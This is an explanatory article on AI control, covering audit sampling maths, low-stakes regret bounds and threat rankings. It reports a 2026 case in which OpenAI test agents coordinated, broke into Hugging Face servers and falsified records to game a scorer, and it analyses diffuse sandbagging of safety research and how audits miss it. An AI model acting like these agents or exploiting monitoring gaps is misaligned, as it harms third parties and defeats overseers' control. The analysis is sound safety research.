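# Concentrated and Diffuse Failures in AI Control, and Where Social Harms Fit

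## How AI control sorts failures, and what the sorting assumes

AI control is a field of AI safety research that studies how people can use AI systems safely even if those systems deliberately work against their overseers. While alignment researchers try to give AI systems the aims their developers intend, control researchers allow for the possibility that this has failed and that a company is unknowingly running a misaligned system (one with unintended aims). They ask which safeguards would still prevent a catastrophe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, describes such safeguards as "safety measures that are robust to intentional subversion by AI systems". Its examples include monitoring by other AI systems, human auditing and methods from cyber security.

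Much of the reasoning in AI control depends on how many bad actions a system would need to take to cause a catastrophe, and how fast it could take them. In a concentrated failure, a small number of actions, or a short time, is enough. In a diffuse failure, which some authors call "non-concentrated", catastrophe takes many bad actions over a long time. The distinction matters mainly because overseers can't examine every action with full care before it takes effect, mostly due to cost.

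### The cost of reviewing everything

Someone who must check every line of AI-written code as carefully as if a hostile author had written it may be better off writing the code without AI. Full review removes most of the value of using AI, so companies review only part of its output, and the gap between what AI writes and what people review is widening. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI now writes 75% or more of their new code. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They expect the volume of output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too advanced for experts to understand.

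*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also measured this at an ordinary software company, whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes, which a colleague normally reviews) from January 2024 to April 2026. Output had nearly reached the target after ten months. Each reviewer's load roughly doubled over the study period, and within months of the order, automated tools were reviewing a larger share of the changes than people were. A growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

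The same study found no increase in the rate at which developers reversed or repaired changes. This is some evidence that lighter review did little harm at this firm, where nobody suspected the AI of hostility. It is weaker evidence about control, because developers reverse or repair a change when they notice a fault, and a misaligned system's faults might go unnoticed.

### Random audits and how they fail

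A system that behaves well in tests before release may behave differently in use, so random audits are a better baseline than pre-release testing. In a random audit, overseers pick a small share of the system's real actions, say 2%, and review them as carefully as they can.

Suppose overseers review each action with probability p, independently of the others, and the system takes n bad actions. The chance that they review none of the bad actions is (1 − p)^n. With p at 2% and five bad actions, this is 0.98^5, or about 90%. With two hundred bad actions, it is 0.98^200, or about 2%. So the same audit usually misses a catastrophe that takes five actions, but almost always samples part of one that takes two hundred. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of five bad actions, overseers would need to audit about 45% of everything the system does, instead of 2%.

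Missing the bad actions in this way is a sampling failure. Overseers can reduce it without auditing more by running a lightweight automated monitor over every action and reserving the resource-intensive audits for the actions that look most suspicious. They can also restrict the system's permissions, so that serious damage takes more steps and they have more chances to catch one.

A failure of latency can happen even when the sample is good. Latency is the time between an action and the correction that follows from reviewing it. Suppose a thousand copies of a system each take one bad action within the same hour. A 2% audit would select about twenty of those actions, enough to reveal the problem. But if a proper review takes two days, the harm may be complete before the first reviewer reaches a conclusion. Overseers could run one copy at a time and wait for each verdict, but the system would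 lose nearly all its usefulness. Suspending the system whenever the monitor flags far more actions than usual would preserve more of it.

An audit can also fail because a reviewer examines a bad action and approves it. Let q be the chance that a reviewer recognises a bad action. The chance that every bad action escapes is then (1 − pq)^n. If q is 0.25, the chance that 200 bad actions all escape a 2% audit (p = 0.02) is 0.995^200, or about 37%, compared with about 2% for a perfect reviewer. If q is zero, all bad actions escape, however many there are.

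This formula is also too generous in one respect, because it treats reviewers' mistakes as independent. A reviewer who misjudges one kind of output will probably misjudge it the same way next time. For that kind of output q is close to zero, however good the reviewer's overall record. Repetition, which is what makes diffuse failures easy to sample, gives no help against a blind spot that every reviewer shares. (Researchers call the wider problem of judging AI work that people cannot easily evaluate "scalable oversight".)

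In practice, a company would probably use several layers of review: an automated monitor, a five-minute check by a person, a two-hour check, two days' work by a small team, and an investigation that could occupy a whole department for months. Whether a failure counts as concentrated depends on the layer, so it's better to treat concentration as a matter of degree. For example, a failure that unfolds over a week is slow compared with the five-minute check but much too fast for the months-long investigation.

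### Christiano's low-stakes setting

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano introduced a related distinction in 2021 for a different purpose. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from the problem of making a system reliable in rare, dangerous moments. He defined a low-stakes setting as one in which no small number of decisions matters much, and only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes setting, a small number of decisions can do unacceptable damage.

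When stakes are low, developers don't have to foresee the hard cases. The system may behave poorly for a while after circumstances change, but it adapts as people rate its new outputs and developers retrain it on those ratings. If each mistake does little harm, the total harm done while the system adapts is also small.

Christiano gave this a mathematical form, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate. Given a perfect training objective, a system that developers keep retraining should achieve a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system would have achieved. The symbols mean the following:

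- Utility is a number that scores how good an outcome is.
- T is the total number of decisions the system makes.
- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is a cap on what any single decision can cost. It bounds the difference in expected utility between one possible output and another at a given step, on the assumption that the system acts well from then on.
- k is the latency, counted in decisions. Developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.
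- O(…) means "at most some constant multiple of", where the constant does not depend on the quantities inside.

The argument assumes that the system acts well from then on because this lets the total shortfall be split into one term per decision. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves as an aligned system would afterwards. Let y_t be the actual output and y*_t the aligned one. The total shortfall is the expected utility of aligned behaviour throughout minus the utility of what the system actually did, or U_1(y*_1) − U_T(y_T). Since U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) and U_t(y_t) both describe the actual output at step t followed by aligned behaviour, they are equal, and the shortfall is the sum of U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) over all steps. Each term is at most ρ, so the total is at most ρT even if the system never learns. Retraining is supposed to reduce that to the order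 of ρk√T.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of ρk/√T, ignoring constants. With a latency of k = 100 decisions, the average over a million decisions is 10% of the maximum loss ρ, and over a hundred million it is 1%.

With the same numbers, k/√T is 100% at ten thousand decisions, which is no better than the trivial cap. In general, the formula improves on that cap only when T exceeds k². The total also keeps rising as the average falls, from 100,000ρ at a million decisions to 1,000,000ρ at a hundred million. Christiano calls the setting low-stakes because the guarantee is meaningful only when ρk, the damage possible before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

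### Where the mathematics comes from

Learning theorists call this kind of shortfall "regret". Qiu, Esposito and colleagues (2026) define it in *Universal Online Convex Optimization With Delayed Feedback* as the learner's cumulative loss minus that of the best fixed decision in hindsight. For convex losses, the best achievable regret over T rounds grows in proportion to √T.

Convex means roughly bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Training works by following slopes. In a bowl, the slope at the current position limits how much better any other position could be, and the proofs add up those limits round by round. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, so the slope at the current position may give no information about a better valley elsewhere, and then the limits used in the proofs no longer hold.

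Nobody has proved Christiano's bound for neural networks, as he acknowledged when he proposed it, but he expected something similar to hold. He reasoned that if the best network is hard to find through training, this limits the aligned system as well as the actual one, so the fair comparison is between the actual system and the best one that training could have found. His argument is plausible but heuristic, and the percentages above are best taken as illustrations of how latency and scale trade off, not as forecasts for any real system.

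His formula may also be too pessimistic about slow correction. Qiu and colleagues report that regret for convex losses with late feedback grows roughly as √(T + D), where D is the sum of all the delays. If all feedback arrives k rounds late, D is about kT and regret is about √(kT), which grows more slowly with k than k√T does.

| Decisions made (T), with k = 100 | Average loss as a share of ρ, from k√T | The same, from √(kT) |
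|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 1% |
| 100,000,000 | 1% | 0.1% |

Both columns omit constants, so only the pattern down each column and the effect of k deserve much weight. But if the convex theory is a reliable guide, late feedback is a smaller obstacle than Christiano's formula suggests, as long as the feedback is correct.

That proviso seems more worrying than convexity. Christiano's result assumes a perfect objective, in which the oversight signal (the rating, by people or machines, that developers use to judge or retrain the system) tracks what is actually good. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in human judgement to cancel out during training, but worry about systematic ones. If raters consistently prefer the worse of two outputs, retraining moves the system towards the worse output, and more data makes that shift more certain.

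### Stakes depend on the setting

"Low-stakes" describes the position an AI system is deployed in, not whether the system itself is harmless. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given context, for a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. An untrustworthy system in that position could do a lot of damage, and much of the sketch concerns restrictions that would make the position low-stakes.

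One copy of the system answers researchers' questions and cannot run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. This second copy runs for a fixed period, for example twelve hours, and does work that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. The resets limit how many coordinated actions the system can take in a row. Every answer and action goes through a debate, in which a second AI looks for flaws and a simulated human judge decides who is right. Developers retrain the system on the outcomes every k steps. Because the finished paper could matter more than any single step, it must pass a more extensive check several times before anyone uses it.

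To complete the case, a developer would have to show that the remaining errors cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome. The sketch uses Z for the smallest number of individually bad actions that would be enough to cause such an outcome in that deployment, and it conservatively assumes that every error has the worst possible effect. Loosening the restrictions lowers Z, even though the system and its error rate do not change.

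The argument fails when the stakes are high, because retraining corrects a system only after it has erred, and even a few errors would be too many. Developers would need assurance in advance that the system was not just pretending to behave well, a claim Buhl and colleagues consider much harder to defend. They don't think anyone could yet build a strong case on their sketch, even for low stakes.

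Buhl and colleagues' sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements, and they call the context low-stakes partly because they expect less systematic human bias on the remaining questions. They also concede that debate might fail to catch errors that are individually innocuous but cumulatively harmful. Both points bear on harms to ordinary users, because a public chatbot is regularly asked value questions by people who are often poorly placed to notice a small, steady bias in its answers.

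### Diffuse failure in Greenblatt's threat list

Under Christiano's definition, a setting can be low-stakes whether the AI in it is malicious or well-meaning but clumsy, and the regret bound treats both cases alike. The distinction between concentrated and diffuse failures comes from control research and makes more assumptions about the AI. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses it in *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, a 2025 list of threats. He writes that most of the threats on the list that are not security breaches require the AI to behave badly in many actions. By "badly" he means differently from how it would have behaved if it weren't actively misaligned.

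Greenblatt's definition, taken literally, leaves out many harms that build up slowly. If a chatbot gives slightly bad advice to millions of people because its training data were poor, that is not a diffuse failure under this definition, since a version without hostile aims would have given the same advice. The setting could still be low-stakes in Christiano's sense, and retraining could fix the problem.

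The two distinctions also do not always match for concentrated failures. A break-in that takes only a few actions is high-stakes regardless of the audit. If even the best reviewer would have failed to recognise those actions, the problem was the audit, and sampling more of them would not have helped.

Greenblatt sorts the threats into three clusters. The first is violations of internal security invariants, which are rules that an AI company needs to keep in force at all times, such as the rule that a monitor watches every AI agent working inside the company. The worst case is a rogue internal deployment, in which copies of the AI run on the company's own computers without anyone monitoring or tracking them. In the second cluster, the AI stays within the security rules but sabotages work that affects AI risk, including safety research. The third covers side effects, where the assigned work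 may be fine but the AI causes trouble in other ways, such as persuading employees to disregard safety concerns or committing crimes in the outside world.

Greenblatt thinks violations of security rules are mostly concentrated and the other two clusters mostly are not. Where a few actions could be disastrous, overseers should sometimes hold suspicious actions until someone has reviewed them, and they need to review quickly so that important work doesn't stall. Where nothing very bad can happen quickly, they can let the work go ahead and review it later. Greenblatt allows for exceptions, such as a single critical piece of work that a few acts of sabotage could ruin, but he expects these to be rare and easy to identify in advance.

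A comment beneath the list objects that he conflates how few actions a harm takes with how soon it becomes irreversible. For example, an AI might produce a batch of training data that would make the next generation of models misaligned. That is one action with very high stakes, yet the developers have plenty of time to examine the data before they train on it. The objection seems right, although the two properties often go together.

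Greenblatt then ranks seven threats. His first priority is preventing rogue internal deployments, and his second is getting useful, unsabotaged work out of possibly misaligned systems. Other security failures, including an AI stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), come third, and substantial manipulation and persuasion comes fourth. He is even less concerned about influence spread thinly across many interactions. He thinks reasonable monitoring would keep most large side effects in check. He names "diffuse influence and manipulation" as most likely to slip through, but says he is "not that worried" about whatever could get past basic checks and training, and that it seems less important to resolve immediately. He grants that it could be more concerning if there were no checks at all.

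Greenblatt reasons partly by comparing harms. He argues that an AI that secretly commanded a quarter of a company's computing power and could tamper with its other work would have de facto control over the company's core operations. Sabotage of safety research would weaken the defences against every other threat. The harm from a slight slant in many conversations looks slow and recoverable by comparison. This is his current guess, and he gives no measurements to support it.

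Greenblatt also restricts the ranking to threats that come from misalignment and could plausibly increase existential risk, and he assumes a developer willing to do something like pause for six months to reduce that risk. Someone could accept every step of his reasoning and still think that an AI's influence on its users does a great deal of harm. The low rank is no evidence about harms short of existential catastrophe, or about harms from systems with no hostile aims.

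### Five conditions for treating a harm as low-stakes

Christiano's setting has a practical advantage for harms to users and society, which is that nobody has to establish whether the AI meant any harm. But his definition leaves much of what makes retraining work in the background. The following checklist brings it forward. It is this reference's own, and neither Christiano nor Greenblatt proposes it. A harm can be handled as low-stakes if:

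1. Some AI output is worse than a well-behaved system's would be.
2. No few outputs do unacceptable damage to anyone.
3. Reviewers can tell better outputs from worse.
4. Correction comes before the damage is large or irreversible.
5. Someone able to correct the system sees the effects and will act.

The first condition is needed because regret measures the difference between what a system did and what an aligned system would have done. Where there is no difference, retraining has nothing to correct, but harm may remain. Christiano imagined a world deteriorating in a thousand tiny pieces that people could not understand, which leaves open whether every piece would have to involve an AI doing something wrong. "Well-behaved" is deliberately wider than Greenblatt's "not actively misaligned", so that a faulty system with no hostile aims counts.

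The second condition adapts Christiano's ρ, which measures a decision's effect on total utility. On that scale, the ruin of one person among a hundred million users is close to nothing, so the condition adds the words "to anyone" to make harm to an individual count. The drawback is that many ordinary products occasionally do grave harm to somebody, and societies manage a good number of them by watching the averages. Much also depends on what counts as "unacceptable", which no formula supplies. Even so, this wording suits social harms better than a measure of total utility, which could miss a death.

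The third condition takes the place of the perfect objective, and it fails when the audit described earlier fails. It is a weaker requirement, because reviewers can make mistakes as long as the mistakes don't consistently lean one way. They also don't have to detect the harm from a single output if comparing many outputs would reveal it.

The fourth condition comes from k and from failures of latency. A long delay is tolerable when the damage accumulates slowly and people can undo it, but even a short delay may be too long when they can't. A harm that breaks this condition or the second belongs with the high-stakes cases, since retraining will come after the damage that mattered.

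The fifth has no counterpart in the mathematics, which assumes that feedback arrives and that the learner uses it. Inside an AI company the assumption is fairly natural, because the firm that bears the damage also keeps the records and can retrain the model. Elsewhere, one organisation may use the system, another may be the only one able to change it, and the people it harms may have no way to reach either. An organisation that could fix the harm may also see it clearly but lose money by fixing it. In such cases the errors will continue even if every decision is minor and every reviewer is competent.

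## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to. In its technical report, OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking anyone without authorisation. The published accounts show how long each step took, which makes the attack useful for deciding what "concentrated" should mean.

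### The test and the break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures hacking skill. In each task, an agent gets software with a known weakness and must exploit that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. Many of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. The agents were instructed to use only the intended weakness and warned that any other approach would fail.

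From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, many with budgets large enough to run for days. It intended each one to work alone and without internet access. It had also switched off the safeguards it applies to its public products, to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not plan to release. Nearly all the others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

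*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did from about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is the Redwood researcher who ranked rogue internal deployments as the top threat. The three found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered an unauthorised way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face.

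Hugging Face had no part in the test. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. But the company had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and hire outside investigators, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI (2026) updated its first public statement to say that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services.

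### Timeline and latency

OpenAI had signs of trouble well before the attack.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
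| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |
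| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

OpenAI's correction therefore began nine days after the attack started and a week after it ended. The agents took less than 12 hours to go from first extracting data from a Hugging Face server, at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, to running commands there by 16:07.

Even the alert on 19 July came from the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network and was not about Hugging Face. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face two days earlier, but as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the delay might have been longer, although Hugging Face's investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence.

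Because of the delay, agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters by the time the company understood what was happening. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and had picked up material that earlier agents left behind.

OpenAI's overseers also had no known part in ending the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators don't know why. The remaining agents carried on, and some of them copied Hugging Face source code on 13 July before the company shut them out.

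### What OpenAI was monitoring

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. These monitors covered many of OpenAI's training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. The evaluations had only ordinary security monitoring, which raised the alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July.

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. However, OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and had used hindsight from it to improve the monitor in its review. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. The staff who responded on 27 June had worked out that agents were using an improvised message board, but they let the run continue. The leaders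 who handled the outage a week later did not know about the message board or grasp its significance.

The behavior also depended heavily on the setting. In later experiments, OpenAI found that using ordinary ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the propensity to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These are the company's own preliminary results, and Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI did not cover the effectiveness of its safeguards.

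### Many actions in a few days

By a simple count of actions, this was a diffuse failure. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events in the attack, and about 700 agents took part. If overseers had reviewed a random 2% of all agents, the sample would have included about fourteen attackers on average, and the chance of missing every attacker would have been 0.98^700, or less than one in a million.

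The audit would still have come too late. A single agent's record often ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits analyzing some 1,300 records, and they had to leave most of the reading to AI. An auditor who only needed to spot a break-in would have been quicker, but the agents were running commands less than twelve hours after they first extracted data.

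A failure is concentrated in number if a few actions are enough to cause the harm, and concentrated in time if the harm is complete before a review can lead to a correction. A batch of corrupted training data can be concentrated in number but not in time. The attack on Hugging Face was concentrated in time but took more than a few actions. Greenblatt lists violations of security rules as mostly concentrated, and the attack fits that description only if concentration in time is enough by itself.

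The count also depends on the unit: the attack was 17,000 events, 700 agents, or one evaluation that OpenAI restarted on 7 July. It is also unclear how many of the agents' actions were necessary. One agent found the first working credentials and the first way in, and another was the first to run commands, so perhaps a much smaller group could have carried out the attack. But Wijk and colleagues think that the agents together achieved things that even a single long-running agent could not have, which makes the minimum hard to guess.

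Christiano's regret bound partly avoids this problem because it measures latency (k) in decisions rather than days. Thousands of agents working in parallel make far more decisions in nine days than one agent would. If each recorded event counts as a decision, k was at least 17,000, and his formula would improve on the trivial cap only after 289 million decisions. The exact figure means little, but a delay of the same number of days is clearly more dangerous when more copies are running.

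### Whether the agents were hostile

The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours of making contact, they could work out the correct flag for any task. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how the agents obtained flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

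OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers. Its first statement said the models were trying to obtain the test solutions, and its August account still names looking up solutions as a primary driver. Either way, the aim was to pass the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's post-mortem, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

Some agents recognized that the attack might be wrong, though. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized", and then reasoned that it still had a goal to reach. Of the 533 agents already established on the message board, more than 90% joined the attack. Others declined, and at least one called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the full investigation, published under the same title, that agents only rarely seemed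 motivated to deceive humans. Their usual target was the automated scorer.

The agents were misaligned, but their persistence on impossible tasks and their habit of cooperating with other agents seem to have been enough to cause the attack, without any hostility toward their overseers. Control researchers usually make stronger assumptions than these. Safeguards designed for a hostile system can therefore be worth having even if nobody ever builds such a system.

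The evidence about motives is limited because Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read most of the records. They found it unreliable, worried that its summaries were too charitable, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. They also did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Hostile agents would probably have been harder to catch. OpenAI's claim of a day's warning depends on the agents having described the attack in reasoning the company could read.

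### The five conditions applied

The condition that clearly failed is that correction must come before the damage is large or irreversible. Hugging Face could replace its credentials and rebuild its servers, but it could not undo the copying of its private code and data. Retraining the model on 20 July would not have undone the copying either.

The requirement that someone who can correct the system sees its effects and will act also failed, at least for a while. Hugging Face saw the effects but did not know whose agents were responsible, and could only defend its own servers. OpenAI could stop the agents but did not know what they had done, and it acted within hours of making the connection. Its failure to stop the runs after the earlier warnings is harder to excuse, because some of its staff had seen the behaviour by then.

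It is less clear whether a few outputs could do unacceptable damage. The full break-in took many actions, but one agent's malicious upload was enough to expose Hugging Face's production credentials, and another agent posted some of them to the message board 26 minutes later. That alone may have been unacceptable for a company whose business depends on keeping other people's data safe.

The remaining two conditions held. The agents behaved plainly worse than a well-behaved system would have, as a comparison with the agents that refused to join shows. Reviewers could also have recognised the worst of the behaviour. OpenAI has an automated reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they take effect. When OpenAI later ran it on a set of records from the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions. The early signs were harder to judge, and the decision of 27 June rested on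 a misjudgement of how serious the behaviour was. But the oversight signal did not have to be perfect to catch a break-in.

### How OpenAI responded

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the family of research models involved, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider pause, in which the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

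A pause suits a failure that is concentrated in time, because a paused system makes no decisions and k stops growing however long the investigation lasts. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. This retraining addresses a likely cause of the attack, but it works more slowly than a pause and can only reduce the chance of another attack.

Evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities gave the company a second reason to slow down. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

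OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. OpenAI aims for the system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is among the most serious, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

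An hour is much better than nine days. If the first alert had come only with the first theft of data from Hugging Face, an hour would have been fast enough to stop the agents before they ran commands on its servers, but not before they shared its credentials. To prevent the sharing too, overseers would have had to catch the agents while they were still looking for a way in, or stop them without waiting for a person to act. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases.

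## Sabotage of safety research through many small errors

In control researchers' standard example of a diffuse failure, a misaligned AI system does safety research inside an AI company and does it slightly worse than it could. This is much slower than the attack on Hugging Face and leaves no evidence as obvious as a break-in, since each flaw looks like an honest mistake. A single failed experiment or wrong diagnosis does the company little harm, because honest researchers produce those too.

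Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "diffuse sandbagging", where sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. The examples include buggy code, needlessly slow experiments, unpromising research directions, and false conclusions on questions where people tend to take the model's word. Each act would be simple, but Anthropic thinks a catastrophe would probably require a very large number of them.

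### How slow damage could end in catastrophe

Bad safety research doesn't hurt anyone until somebody relies on it. Greenblatt, in his threat list for Redwood Research, hopes that developers can eventually hand safety work over to AI systems that are really aligned and more capable than people, though not vastly so. Sabotage could ruin this plan by leaving the new systems misaligned when people start to depend on them, or by leaving the safeguards around them too weak. METR's (2026) review of Anthropic's report likewise treats sabotage of research as an intermediate outcome that creates the conditions for a later catastrophe.

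Suppose a company uses AI to develop a test for unintended aims in new models. Over a year, hundreds of small errors make the test less sensitive. The company then trains a stronger model, the test finds nothing wrong, and the company gives the model broad permissions. The errors accumulated slowly, but the harm comes from a single decision that relied on the weakened test. If the stronger model then helps to develop the next test, the problem may get worse with each generation.

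Sabotage could also do damage by slowing safety research, even if every result is correct. If the research takes several times as long as it should while other AI development continues, the company will have weaker safeguards when it needs them.

### How many tasks overseers would have to review

An audit of 2% of actions will almost always include at least one of two hundred bad ones, but a reviewer who finds a flaw can't tell whether the system intended it. Overseers therefore have to check whether flaws are more common than expected.

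Suppose overseers know that honest work contains an error in 5% of tasks, and the suspect system's true rate is 7%. They accept a 5% chance of accusing an honest system (a one-sided 5% test) and want an 80% chance of catching a system whose rate really is 7% (80% power). With h for the honest rate and s for the suspect rate, the number of tasks they must review is approximately

n = [ (1.645 × √(h(1 − h)) + 0.842 × √(s(1 − s))) / (s − h) ]²

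The square roots measure how much the result of a single task varies by chance. The multipliers 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. With these rates, the fraction is about 0.573 divided by 0.02, and squaring it gives about 820 tasks. In that sample, an honest system would average 41 errors and the suspect system 57, and overseers would raise the alarm at 52 or more.

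If a careful review takes two hours, 820 reviews would take one person about ten months. At a 2% audit rate, the system must complete about 41,000 tasks before the sample is large enough. By then it will have sabotaged roughly 820 tasks, in addition to the 2,050 that would have contained honest errors anyway.

Other assumptions change these numbers a great deal:

| Assumption | Suspect tasks to review | Suspect tasks completed, at a 2% audit rate |
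|---|---|---|
| Honest rate 5%, suspect rate 10% | 150 | 7,500 |
| Honest rate 5%, suspect rate 7% | 820 | 41,000 |
| Honest rate 5%, suspect rate 6% | 3,120 | 156,000 |
| 5% against 7%, honest rate unknown | 1,740, plus 1,740 honest tasks | 87,000 |
| 5% against 7%, reviewers miss half of all errors | 1,690 | 85,000 |
| 5% against 7%, both problems at once | 3,600, plus 3,600 honest tasks | 180,000 |

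When overseers don't know how often an honest system would make errors, they have to estimate the rate from work they trust, which is hard to find. People or an older, weaker model could supply it, but their error rates would differ from the suspect system's for reasons unrelated to sabotage. Overseers could instead compare the system's safety research with its other research. Anthropic is not confident that this would reveal sandbagging, because research areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

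If reviewers miss half the errors, the observed rates fall to 2.5% and 3.5%, and overseers need about twice as many reviews. This assumes overseers know what share of errors reviewers miss. If they instead expect to see errors in 5% of honest tasks, a system with an observed rate of 3.5% will look unusually good.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are equally likely to miss every kind of error. If they catch half the honest errors but only a quarter of the extra ones, the observed error rate is 2.5% without the extra errors and 3% with them. Overseers then need about 6,400 reviews to detect the difference, or 320,000 tasks at a 2% audit rate. If reviewers catch none of the extra errors, no sample is large enough to detect them.

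A large AI company might get through 41,000 tasks in days, since OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. Careful review would then be the bottleneck. Overseers who ran an independent test of this kind every month would also have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the system were honest. Even a correct alarm shows only that the error rate is too high, which may have an innocent cause.

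### Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

Anthropic has published several reports on the risk that its models' own actions will contribute to a later catastrophe. The first, a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, 2025), concludes that the risk is very low but not completely negligible. The report on Opus 4.6 reaches nearly the same conclusion. Both list diffuse sandbagging as the first of several pathways to catastrophe and rate each reason for reassurance as strong, moderate or weak.

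The only argument against the likelihood of diffuse sandbagging that gets a strong rating is that the models seem unlikely to want to do it. Anthropic argues that a model would have to sandbag very often, across many separate tasks, and would therefore need a consistent harmful aim. It looked for such aims in Opus 4.6 with simulated scenarios, studies of the model's internal workings, monitoring of early use and tests by outsiders, and found no evidence of any. Models that its researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned tended to misbehave inconsistently or confess readily, which suggests that a small accident in training would not produce a model that sabotages work subtly.

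The second reason is that people still take part in and review all critical parts of the research. The 2025 report rated this as moderate and estimated that selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a given experiment or safeguard. By February 2026, Anthropic had lowered the rating to weak and raised the estimate to fourfold. Even a delay of that size could be serious if the company keeps training stronger models in the meantime.

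Anthropic rates monitoring as weak in both reports. It thinks its monitors or staff would be fairly likely to catch a model that sandbagged regularly and on purpose, but concedes they might miss occasional cases. In the 2026 report, it adds that training on checkable coding and machine-learning tasks discourages sandbagging on them, and that this effect probably carries over somewhat to safety research. Its models have improved in similar ways on safety-related and other tests, which is mildly reassuring. But it did not directly train Opus 4.6 to do well on safety research.

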